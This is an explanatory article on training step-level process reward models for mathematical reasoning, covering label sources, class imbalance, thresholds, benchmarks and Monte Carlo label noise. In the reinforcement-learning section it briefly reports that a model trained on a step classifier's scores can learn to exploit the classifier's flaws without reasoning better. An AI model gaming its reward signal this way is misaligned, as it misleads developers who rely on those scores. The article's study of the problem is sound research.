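# Class imbalance and noisy labels in training step-level reward classifiers

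## What is a step classifier, and how is it trained and tested?

A step classifier is a machine-learning model that checks a worked solution one step at a time. It takes a problem and the solution so far, and scores the latest step between 0 and 1 for correctness. Researchers call this a process reward model (PRM), in contrast to an outcome reward model, which predicts only whether the final answer is right. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where large language models write long solutions and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. Developers train step classifiers on large collections of labelled steps, in which correct steps often far outnumber wrong ones and automatically produced labels are often mistaken.

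### Steps, labels and scores

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates step labelling with a short algebra problem, adapted here. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? The correct answer is 14. The solution below goes wrong at step 5, where the right-hand side should be 6x − 14. The scores are invented.

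| Step | Text | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | The denominator is then 3x − 7. | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Expanding gives 5x = 6x − 7. | 0 | 0.30 |
| 6 | Therefore x = 7. | depends on convention | 0.40 |
| 7 | The numerator is 7. | depends on convention | 0.35 |

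A step is a unit of text, usually a line or a paragraph. A step label is 1 if the step is correct (a positive step) and 0 if it is incorrect (a negative step). The step score is the classifier's estimate of whether the step is correct, and a threshold determines whether the step is accepted or rejected. With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier accepts steps 1 to 4 and rejects the rest.

A step classifier usually begins as an ordinary language model. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number, and read that number at the last token (word fragment) of each step. Lightman and colleagues kept the word-predicting layer and trained the model to predict a label token after each step. Both designs can score every step in one pass over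 the solution.

### The training loss

The standard training objective is binary cross-entropy, applied at each step. In the notation of Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lightly simplified, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,s)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big( y_i \log r_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1 - r_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})\big)\Big)\right]$$

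Here x is the problem and s is a solution with K labelled steps, both drawn from the training set 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over that set. The i-th step is s_i, its label is y_i, and the steps before it are s_{<i}. The score r_θ is the classifier's output for that step, given the problem and the earlier steps, and θ is the classifier's adjustable weights. Training changes θ to reduce the loss 𝓛.

When the label is 0 or 1, only one of the two terms contributes to the loss. For step 1 in the example, the loss is −log 0.98, or about 0.02. For step 5, which has label 0, it is −log(1 − 0.30), or about 0.36. If the classifier had given step 5 a score of 0.90, the loss would have been about 2.3, because the loss rises steeply when the classifier is confidently wrong. The formula applies to each step separately and weights both labels equally.

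### Where the labels come from

Human annotators are the oldest source of step labels. For PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, people marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or, if ambiguous, neutral. The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For most of the collection, the team chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that its current best classifier rated highly, because these must contain at least one mistake that the classifier had missed.

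Monte Carlo labelling replaces the annotator with sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a second model, the completer, to continue the solution from a given step to a final answer several times. Each continuation is called a rollout. A hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise, while a soft label is the fraction of rollouts that reach it. If one of eight rollouts from step 5 of the example corrects the slip and reaches 14, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.125. The method needs only problems with known answers, and *Math-Shepherd* used it with eight rollouts per step to label about 440,000 solutions.

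A judge label comes from a language model asked to check each step of a solution directly, whereas a Monte Carlo label measures the chance of success from that step on. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, to judge the steps of 860,000 solutions.

Proofs may have no final answer to compare, but software can sometimes check their steps. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a language model writes each step both in ordinary language and in the formal language of Lean, a proof checker. Lean checks the formal steps in order, and the classifier trains on only the ordinary-language steps.

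### What to do with steps after the first error

Step 6 of the example applies valid algebra to a false equation. It is not obvious whether the step should count as correct, and dataset builders have handled such cases differently.

One convention is to drop every step after the first error. Lightman and colleagues had human labellers stop there, partly to limit the cost and partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Zhang and colleagues deleted all steps after the first one labelled 0, reasoning that the validity of those steps no longer mattered and that keeping them might confuse the model.

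The other convention is to label the later steps too. The usual rule is to mark them all negative, as in the human annotation scheme that *AutoPRM* (2024) describes. In a variant, annotators judge each later step on its own merits. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats the choice as an inductive bias (a built-in assumption of the model) and argues that it does not change a whole solution's score at the theoretical optimum.

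How to label the steps after the first error matters more in real training data, because it changes the balance of labels. In the example, dropping steps 6 and 7 leaves four positive steps and one negative. Labeling them negative gives four positive and three negative, while judging them only on whether each follows from the previous step gives six positive and one negative. Two datasets built from the same solutions can therefore differ sharply in how rare wrong steps appear.

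### From step scores to uses

Most applications need one number for a whole solution. There are three common ways to get it:

- **Minimum.** The solution is as good as its weakest step, which gives 0.30 in the example. Wang and colleagues used this rule.
- **Product.** Multiplying all the step scores gives about 0.04. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.
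- **Last step.** The final score alone, here 0.35, serves as the verdict on everything before it.

Multiplying the step scores puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Ten steps scored 0.97 each give a product of 0.74, and twenty give 0.54. The effect can be small in practice. Lightman and colleagues compared the product with the minimum, counting neutral steps as either positive or negative, and all four accuracies were between 77.4% and 78.2%. The last-step rule depends more on the labelling convention. If the training labels stop at the first error, the classifier's scores for any later steps are extrapolations.

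The simplest use of a solution score is Best-of-N, in which a language model writes N solutions and the classifier picks the one with the highest score. N ranges from 8 in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues to 256 for Wang and colleagues and 1,860 for Lightman and colleagues.

In guided search, the classifier is used earlier, while the solution is still incomplete. The language model proposes several next steps, the classifier scores them, and the search continues only from the best. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a system for generating software tests that proposes four candidate next steps for each path it keeps.

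Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the language model itself. Wang and colleagues gave the model a reward at the end of every step, instead of the conventional single reward at the end of the response. Reinforcement learning demands the most of the classifier, because the model adapts to whatever the classifier rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step classifier's scores can learn to exploit the classifier's systematic flaws without reasoning any better.

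### Two kinds of mistake

A step classifier can mark a wrong step as correct, which is a false acceptance, or a correct step as wrong, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong steps it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct steps it rejects. Together, these rates are more informative than accuracy, the share of all steps it judges correctly, because they measure performance on wrong and correct steps separately.

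Take 1,000 steps, of which 900 are correct and 100 wrong, and three hypothetical classifiers:

| Classifier | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Useful checker | 20 | 120 | 86.0% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Same checker, stricter threshold | 5 | 400 | 59.5% | 5% | 44.4% |

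The classifier that accepts every step has the best accuracy but is useless as a checker. In the last two rows, the underlying scores are the same, but raising the threshold cuts false acceptances from 20 to 5 and rejects 280 more correct steps. A training method that only lowers all the scores has the same effect. A proposed remedy has made the classifier better at telling right from wrong only if one error rate falls without a matching rise in the other.

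The threshold is usually 0.5, but it can be set differently. When Lightman and colleagues used a large classifier to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as wrong if the probability of a negative label was above 20%, because they had noticed that the large classifier was slightly biased towards positive labels.

### How ProcessBench and PRMBench work

Best-of-N accuracy measures a classifier only indirectly, because it is based only on final answers and also depends on the model that writes the solutions. Two benchmarks test the classifier's verdicts on individual steps directly.

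For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,400 solutions written by twelve open-source language models. The problems came from four public test sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to Olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Because the models break up their text differently, the team had another model re-divide each solution into logically complete steps. The team then picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers and gave each to three doctoral-level mathematics experts. If they disagreed, the team added experts, up to five in all, until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts did not reach agreement, and acknowledges that this may have removed some of the hardest cases.

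The task is to name the earliest wrong step, or to return −1 if there is none. The benchmark ignores later steps because Zheng and colleagues regard their correctness as ambiguous. A step classifier's answer is the first step that scores below the threshold. The benchmark counts from zero, so the classifier in the example would correctly return 4 for step 5. If it had also scored step 3 below 0.5, it would have returned 2 and failed, even though it also rejected the real error.

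The benchmark's main figure combines two accuracies. One, a_err, is the share of flawed solutions in which the classifier finds the exact first error. The other, a_cor, is the share of error-free solutions that it passes in full. ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{cor}}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. Even a small rate of false rejection lowers the score considerably. If a classifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, each independently, it passes an error-free eight-step solution only 66% of the time.

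F1 still depends on the threshold, which papers set in different ways. For classifiers that output a raw score, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K problems and applied it to the other three sets. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) fixes the threshold at 0.5. Part of the difference between two published F1 scores can therefore come from the choice of threshold.

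Song, Su and colleagues (2025) created the errors in *PRMBench* by having the language model GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified kind of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, in nine categories under three headings. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a domain where they do not apply, and errors stated with great confidence. Sensitivity covers missing conditions, subtly altered statements and, as a control, several different correct solutions to the same problem. Volunteers inspected a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable.

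A classifier must judge every step here, including those after the first error. The overall score, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores (each the harmonic mean of precision and recall), one for identifying correct steps and one for identifying wrong steps. The second is essential because most steps are correct. The average item has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so a classifier that accepts everything would score about 0.91 on the first measure and zero on the second. Song and colleagues chose the weights to spread out the tested models' scores, so PRMScore is better suited to ranking classifiers than to measuring how reliable any one of them is. The simplicity items also count redundant steps as faults even though they are mathematically valid, so a classifier trained only on correctness can lose marks for accepting them.

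## How rare are wrong steps, and what does that do to a classifier?

Correct steps outnumber wrong ones even in collections that consist mostly of failed solutions. In PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions end in the right answer. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* to argue that training data biases step classifiers towards approval. The figures come from Lightman and colleagues, and how to interpret them depends on how one counts the neutral labels.

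### Neutral steps and the 73.1%

The remaining 26.9% of steps may all be wrong, or some may be neutral, such as steps that contain no error but make no progress.

The second reading fits the rest of the data better. PRM800K has nearly 11 labels per solution, and for most of the collection the annotators stopped at the first error. If 26.9% of the labels were negative, the average solution would contain almost three wrong steps, but the stopping rule allows little more than one. It allows more than one because annotators also rated some alternative versions of a step. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the neutral labels separately and reports 76% positive, 12% neutral and 12% negative.

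Anyone who trains on PRM800K has to decide how to treat the neutral steps. *DuaShepherd* (2025) counts them as correct, which on the *Athena* figures gives 88 positive steps to 12 negative. Dropping them gives 86 to 14, and counting them as wrong gives 76 to 24. The same human judgements can therefore give anywhere from about three to more than seven positive steps per negative one. The 73.1% cited by Agrawal and colleagues is probably at the low end of that range, so it would understate the imbalance for a classifier trained as *DuaShepherd* was.

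### Proportions in other datasets

| Dataset | Source of labels | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Positive steps per negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | People | 76% | 12% | 12% | 6.3 |
| MC-300K | Monte Carlo | 81% | none | 19% | 4.3 |
| Athena-5K | Monte Carlo, two completers in agreement | 79% | none | 21% | 3.8 |
| PULSE training set | Language model, partly checked by people | 74% | none | 26% | 2.8 |

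MC-300K and Athena-5K both come from *Athena*, which covers problems with images as well as text. Wang and colleagues labelled the roughly 300,000 solutions in MC-300K with *Math-Shepherd*'s method, so MC-300K's 81% gives some idea of what that method produces, although the models and problems differ from those in the original paper. Hard Monte Carlo labels also lean positive, since one lucky rollout is enough to mark a step as correct.

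*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the medical figures. It trains a small network to detect factual errors from a language model's internal activations. This differs from a standard step classifier but needs the same kind of labels. Of the 4,348 training steps, 1,132 contain an error. Each step is labeled independently, so a valid inference from a false premise passes, but a step that repeats a false claim fails. In one example, a model misidentifies the pattern of blood flow in the leg veins at step 5 and repeats the claim while building on it in steps 6 and 7, so three of the seven steps are wrong.

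*VisualPRM* (2025) also describes its training data as imbalanced. The dataset has about 2 million steps, with an average of 5.6 steps per solution and 16 rollouts per step.

### Why correct steps outnumber wrong ones

Agrawal and colleagues offer two explanations for why wrong steps are rare. Correct solutions are easier to collect from public data, and a single wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, even if every other step is correct. The first explanation cannot account for the imbalance in PRM800K, where six out of seven solutions fail. The second can, because a long solution that fails may still consist mostly of correct steps.

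If a model writes ten-step solutions and gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 35% of its solutions will be free of errors.

The class balance also depends on how the dataset builder treats the steps after the first error. A ten-step solution whose first error is at step 7 gives six positive labels and one negative if the builder drops the later steps, and six positive and four negative if the builder marks them wrong. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes dropping them as the typical practice in Monte Carlo labelling, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise records only the position of the first error. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), each label indicates whether all the steps so far are correct, so every step after the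 first error is negative.

Across the imaginary model's output, dropping the later steps gives 90% positive labels, and marking them wrong gives 59%. Real errors are less evenly spread. In the benchmark that accompanies *VisualPRM*, the error rate rises with the position of the step, so cutting solutions short removes the part where errors are most common.

PRM800K shows how the choice of solutions affects the mix. Lightman and colleagues collected the labels in two phases:

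| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end in the correct answer | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

In phase 1, annotators often rated several candidates for the next step and continued from a good one. Most solutions therefore succeeded, but the rejected candidates stayed in the data as wrong steps. In phase 2, which supplied roughly 94% of the labels judging by these percentages, annotators rated complete solutions written by a model. Most of these were failed solutions that the team's best classifier had rated highly. The share of successful solutions fell by 72 percentage points from phase 1 to phase 2, but the share of correct steps rose by more than 15 points because each failed solution contributed a run of good steps before the error where the annotator stopped.

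This selection also made phase 2 favour subtle errors over blatant ones, because a solution gets a high rating only if the classifier finds no step clearly wrong. The wrong steps in PRM800K are therefore more instructive, but also harder to tell from correct ones. A classifier relies most on how common each kind of step is when it cannot tell them apart.

### How the mix enters the score

Consider all the training steps that look alike to the classifier, and let p be the share of them with a positive label. If the classifier gives them all the score r, their average cross-entropy loss and its derivative are:

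$$L(r) = -p\ln r-(1-p)\ln(1-r), \qquad L'(r) = -\frac{p}{r}+\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

The derivative is zero at r = p, so the ideal score is the posterior probability: the chance that the label is positive, given everything the classifier can see. Bayes' rule splits this probability into two parts when one writes it as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "correct" divided by the chance of "wrong":

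$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{wrong})} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here π is the share of positive labels in the training set. The first term on the right measures how strongly the step's content suggests that the step is correct or wrong. The second term, the prior log-odds, depends only on π, so it is the same for every step.

With π = 0.731, the prior log-odds are ln(0.731/0.269), or about 1.0. If a step's features are equally common among correct and wrong steps, the first term is zero and the step scores 0.73, which is above a threshold of 0.5. A step falls below the threshold only if its features are more than about 2.7 times as common among wrong steps as among correct ones. A step whose features are twice as common among wrong steps still passes with a score of 0.58, whereas it would score 0.33 if the training set were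 balanced.

The other ways of counting change the offset considerably. If neutral steps count as correct, the 88-to-12 mix gives prior log-odds of 2.0, a score of 0.88 for a step without evidence, and a required ratio of 7.3. In the ten-step example, a step without evidence scores 0.86 if we drop the later steps and 0.60 if we mark them wrong.

In practice, the classifier's input also includes the problem and the position of the step, so it can learn a separate base rate for each situation. If late steps are more often wrong, it can score them lower based on position alone. The single number π is the average of these base rates.

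An ideally trained classifier's scores average exactly 0.731 on data with 73.1% positive labels, so Agrawal and colleagues' claim that cross-entropy amplifies the imbalance is too strong for that case. The threshold exaggerates the imbalance by turning every score of 0.73 into a full acceptance. Measurements are needed to determine whether real classifiers score higher than the ideal.

### When the offset helps and when it harms

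The offset is correct if the classifier is used on steps with the same mix of right and wrong as in training. Among 1,000 steps with no evidence either way, 731 are right and 269 are wrong, so accepting them all causes 269 mistakes and rejecting them all causes 731. Without the offset, the classifier would have no basis for choosing between the two.

The offset becomes an error when the mix changes. The two test sets of Zhao and colleagues illustrate how easily this happens. Their training steps are 26.0% wrong. The held-out questions from the same medical exam have 36.4% wrong steps, because the model often fails those questions, and a set of biology questions has 22.1%. Suppose that correct and wrong steps otherwise look the same in all three sets. A classifier trained with plain cross-entropy would then need a threshold of about 0.62 on the medical questions and 0.45 on the biology questions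 to make the fewest mistakes. (Zhao and colleagues weighted their loss to counter the imbalance, so these thresholds do not apply to their own network.)

A threshold of 0.5 also assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a false acceptance costs C_FA and a false rejection costs C_FR, accepting a step with probability p of being correct has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FA, and rejecting it costs pC_FR. The best threshold is the point where the two are equal:

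$$t = \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{FR}}$$

If a false acceptance is three times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold should be 0.75, and the step with no evidence and a score of 0.73 now fails. Lightman and colleagues used a 20% cut-off for negative labels, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.8. That would suit a case where a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a false rejection.

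Agrawal and colleagues argue that when a classifier guides a language model, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. A false rejection discards a good step, so the search has to look further, while a false acceptance can send the search down a wrong branch or, during training, reward the model for flawed reasoning. The argument is weaker where correct alternatives are scarce, since a search that rejects the only good step may not find another.

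### A shifted threshold and poor discrimination

The prior log-odds add the same amount to every step's score, so they don't change the order of the scores. Raising the threshold by that amount undoes their effect completely. No threshold can fix poor discrimination, where the classifier gives many wrong steps higher scores than correct ones.

Both faults produce false acceptances, and they make each other worse. The table below compares two hypothetical classifiers trained on the 88-to-12 mix. For the sharp one, the evidence term follows a bell curve centred on +2 for correct steps and −2 for wrong steps, with a standard deviation of 2. The weak one has centres of +0.5 and −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

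| Classifier | Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.50 | 50% | 2% |
| Sharp | 0.88 | 16% | 16% |
| Weak | 0.50 | 93% | 1% |
| Weak | 0.88 | 31% | 31% |

At the usual threshold, even the sharp classifier accepts half of all wrong steps. Moving the threshold to 0.88 removes the offset and makes both of its error rates 16%. The weak classifier also improves, but it still misclassifies nearly a third of the steps in each class. We therefore can't tell which fault a classifier has from a high false acceptance rate alone.

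Plotting both error rates at every threshold, as Agrawal and colleagues do for their own method, can distinguish a change that only trades one error for the other, which moves a classifier along its curve, from better discrimination, which moves the curve itself. A common summary of the curve is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on the threshold or the proportion of wrong steps.

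The medical data include a real case in which discrimination barely changed but the operating point moved. Zhao and colleagues' network, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an AUROC of 0.739 on the medical questions and 0.727 on the biology questions. Their precision and recall figures imply that, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the false acceptance rate rose from 14% to 32% and the false rejection rate fell from 48% to 34%. The change in the mix of correct and incorrect steps cannot have caused this directly, because each rate is calculated within one class. The scores themselves had shifted towards "correct". Someone who looked only at false acceptances would conclude that the network had become much worse at spotting errors.

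Poor discrimination harms Best-of-N under either the minimum or the product rule, and it harms ProcessBench too, but the effect of the offset varies among them. With the minimum rule, adding a constant to every step's log-odds doesn't change the ranking of solutions, so the same solution wins. With the product rule, an offset that raises every score shrinks the penalty on long solutions, which can change the winner. ProcessBench depends on a threshold, so the offset has its full effect there.

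### What few wrong steps do to learning

Imbalance in the training data can also make the classifier worse at distinguishing correct steps from wrong ones. Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the classifier's weights. For a simple classifier with fixed features, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives each step's contribution to the gradient as the score minus the label, multiplied by the step's features. At a score of 0.98, the features are multiplied by −0.02 for a correct step (label 1) and by 0.98 for a wrong step (label 0).

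Early in training, when all scores are near 0.5, each step contributes about equally to the gradient. With 88 positive steps for every 12 negative, positive steps supply 88% of the total, and the quickest way to lower the loss is to raise every score. Once the scores reach 0.88, the 88 positive steps push scores up by 0.12 each and the 12 negative steps push them down by 0.88 each, so both totals are about 10.6. The common explanation that easy positive steps dominate the gradient therefore describes the start of training better than the rest of it.

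Easy positive steps still contribute very little to training. In the same simplified setting, the expected squared size of a step's gradient at the optimum is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the true probability that the step is correct. This value is about 13 times as large for a step with q = 0.5 as for one with q = 0.98. The wasted computation is modest, however, because a classifier must process steps 1 to 6 anyway to score step 7.

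The more lasting problem is a shortage of errors to learn from. A classifier cannot learn from the training labels to recognize a sign error or a misapplied theorem if the wrong steps include hardly any examples. The number and variety of wrong steps therefore matter more than their share. If 12% of PRM800K's 800,000 labels are negative, it holds about 96,000 wrong steps, or eight for each of its 12,000 problems. The PULSE training set is much better balanced, which builds a smaller offset into the scores, but it has only 1,132 wrong steps, which can cover far fewer kinds of mistake.

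For the same reason, a more balanced ratio of labels may add little information. Marking steps 8 to 10 of the ten-step solution as wrong changes the ratio of correct to wrong steps from 6:1 to 6:4, but the solution still contains only one original error. A classifier that detects the mistake at step 7 can label the last three steps correctly without using their content.

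## How do automatic step labels go wrong?

Monte Carlo labels go wrong when the completer recovers from a wrong step or fails after a correct one. Judge labels go wrong when the language model misreads the step itself, usually by overlooking an error.

### How Monte Carlo labelling works

Monte Carlo labelling samples k rollouts from each step and checks how many reach the known answer. In a simplified version of the notation that Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, use, the soft label ĉ_t and the hard label y_t of step t are:

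$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i, \qquad y_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat{c}_t > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{c}_t = 0\end{cases}$$

J_i is 1 if rollout i reaches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Ding and colleagues check each step in order from step 1, stop when no rollout from a step succeeds, and record that step as the first error. With eight rollouts per step, labeling a ten-step solution can take 80 rollouts.

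In the algebra example, one lucky rollout was enough to give the faulty step 5 a hard label of 1. Suppose all eight rollouts then fail from step 6, which concludes that x = 7. The method records the first error at step 6, one step too late. The training data then contain the real mistake as a positive example and a valid inference from it as a negative one.

### Repaired errors and failed continuations

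A strong completer often notices an earlier mistake and corrects it, so the wrong step gets labelled correct. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, where the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly reduces 10101 to 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime. A completer that notices this error can still reach the right answer, 40. A classifier that Xie and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo labels gave the false step a score of 0.89.

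A weak completer causes the opposite error. If it cannot finish the problem even from a correct step, all its rollouts fail and the step gets a negative label. In another example from Xie and colleagues, the same classifier gives a score of only 0.40 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. A single score can't be traced to particular training labels, but both examples are consistent with training on labels that contain these errors.

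Changing the completer reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Ding and colleagues point out that a very capable model may solve an easy problem, and a weak model may fail an Olympiad problem, whatever steps they start from, so the rollouts reveal little about the step. Labels are most informative when the completer's ability matches the difficulty of the problem.

Faulty answer keys may also cause labeling errors. When Ding and colleagues added synthetic mathematics problems to their training data, performance fell significantly. They suspect that many of the problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers. A completer that reasons correctly from a correct step will never match a wrong reference answer.

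### Why more rollouts do not solve the problem

Let v be the chance that a single rollout from a given step reaches the known answer. The number of successes in k rollouts then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, use this to show that the soft label is an unbiased estimate of v:

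$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}_t] = v, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat{c}_t] = \frac{v(1-v)}{k}$$

If v is 0.1, the soft label has a standard deviation of about 0.11 with eight rollouts and 0.01 with 800. More rollouts bring the label closer to 0.1, but they don't show why v is 0.1. The step may be wrong and the completer repairs it one time in ten, or the step may be correct but the problem is so hard that the completer solves it only one time in ten.

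Zhang and colleagues describe this as the difference between a process reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, and a value model, which predicts future success. Xie and colleagues add that v depends on the completer, but a step's correctness does not.

Whether Monte Carlo labels are noisy therefore depends on what the classifier is for. Sun and colleagues want a value model, which predicts the chance of success, so their only problem is the variance from using few rollouts. They combine the estimates for each step and the next, which reduces the variance by about as much as increasing the number of rollouts from eight to ten. This improved Best-of-32 accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.2 percentage points. A value model can reasonably guide a search that only needs to reach the right answer, but it is unsuitable for finding the first error.

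For hard labels, more rollouts make false acceptance worse. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* gives the probability of a positive label, here in the notation above:

$$P(y_t = 1) = 1-(1-v)^k$$

If the completer recovers from a wrong step in 10% of rollouts, the step has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, of getting a positive label with 8 rollouts. The probability rises to 81% with 16 rollouts and 99.9% with 64. Extra rollouts also make correct steps on hard problems more likely to get a positive label, so they reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances.

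The same study used a dataset of 3.17 million steps from problems with images, each labelled with 16 rollouts. Only 3.57% of the steps had no successful rollout and so counted as wrong. This share may be low partly because the solutions were good, since the average success rate was 86%. But the rule also gives a positive label to a step with one success and 15 failures. In the study's statistical model, the fewer successes a positive step has, the more likely it is that its true chance of success is low.

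### Why stricter thresholds made classifiers worse

Zhang and colleagues tested whether requiring more than one successful rollout to label a step correct would improve the labels. They used 3 million training examples with eight rollouts per step, and varied the threshold from 1/8 to 7/8. Both Best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench performance fell as the threshold rose. They concluded that a step should be labeled wrong only if every rollout fails.

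*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* found the same pattern with 16 rollouts. It measured F1 on a human-labelled benchmark of problems with images, for classifiers built on two different base models:

| Training label | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if any rollout succeeds | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Positive if more than 1 of 16 succeeds | 64.3 | 65.3 |
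| Positive if more than 2 of 16 succeed | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft label | 61.5 | 62.2 |

The lenient rule can let through many wrong steps and still be the best choice, because a stricter rule also rejects correct steps on hard problems. Consider 1,000 steps in an invented dataset. Of these, 800 are correct steps on easy problems (v = 0.9), 100 are correct steps on hard problems (v = 0.2), and 100 are wrong steps that the completer sometimes repairs (v = 0.1). The binomial distribution gives these expected results for eight rollouts:

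| Successes needed for a positive label | Wrong steps labelled correct | Correct steps labelled wrong | All negative labels | Share of negative labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 17 | 60 | 72% |
| 2 | 19 | 50 | 131 | 62% |
| 4 | 1 | 95 | 194 | 51% |

Requiring four successes removes nearly all the false acceptances, but almost half of the negative labels then belong to correct steps. A classifier trained on them would learn to reject difficult reasoning as well as wrong reasoning. The total number of mistakes falls slightly, from 74 to 69, when the rule requires two successes, so the total alone would not predict the results of Zhang and colleagues. The negative labels become less accurate each time the threshold rises. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* similarly explains that steps with few successes include both wrong steps later repaired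 by luck and hard but correct steps, and that a stricter threshold labels the hard ones negative.

By this reasoning, a strict threshold should do less harm if it adjusts for the problem's difficulty. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* provides some evidence from software testing. Its rule divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and labels the step positive if the ratio reaches a threshold. A correct step on a hard problem can reach the threshold even if the success rate after it is low, because the rate before it was low too.

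The study used each resulting classifier to guide a search for test cases that expose a bug and predict the correct output. The success rate rose from 11.4% with a threshold of 0.1 to 15.1% with 0.9, then fell to 14.0% with 1.1. The highest threshold excludes steps that preserve the chance of success without improving it. These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because the task differs from mathematics and the study had already removed problems on which all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed.

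Soft labels need no threshold, but they still mix difficulty with correctness. A correct step with v = 0.2 gets a label of about 0.2, which trains the classifier to rate the step as probably wrong. In the image study, soft labels scored more than three points below the lenient hard rule. In an early experiment by Zhang and colleagues, classifiers trained on hard and soft labels had the same average ProcessBench F1, 40.2.

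### How often Monte Carlo labels are wrong

Ding and colleagues measured these errors by relabelling ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, for which human experts had already located the first error. They tested four completers with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen2.5-Math, and ran eight rollouts per step. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch. They call the share of successful attempts the model's "self-confidence", although it doesn't measure how sure the model is.

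Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solved, which supports the explanation that a weak completer fails after correct steps. The pattern for labels that placed the error too late depended on the completer. With the stronger Qwen completer, these labels were concentrated on problems that it usually solved, as expected if it was repairing mistakes. With the Llama completer, they were spread more evenly.

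Ding and colleagues then examined problems with a success rate of at least 75%. When a completer correctly detected that a solution contained an error but located it wrongly, it usually placed the error too late. Most of these labels were only slightly off, so they would often train a classifier on a step near the actual error.

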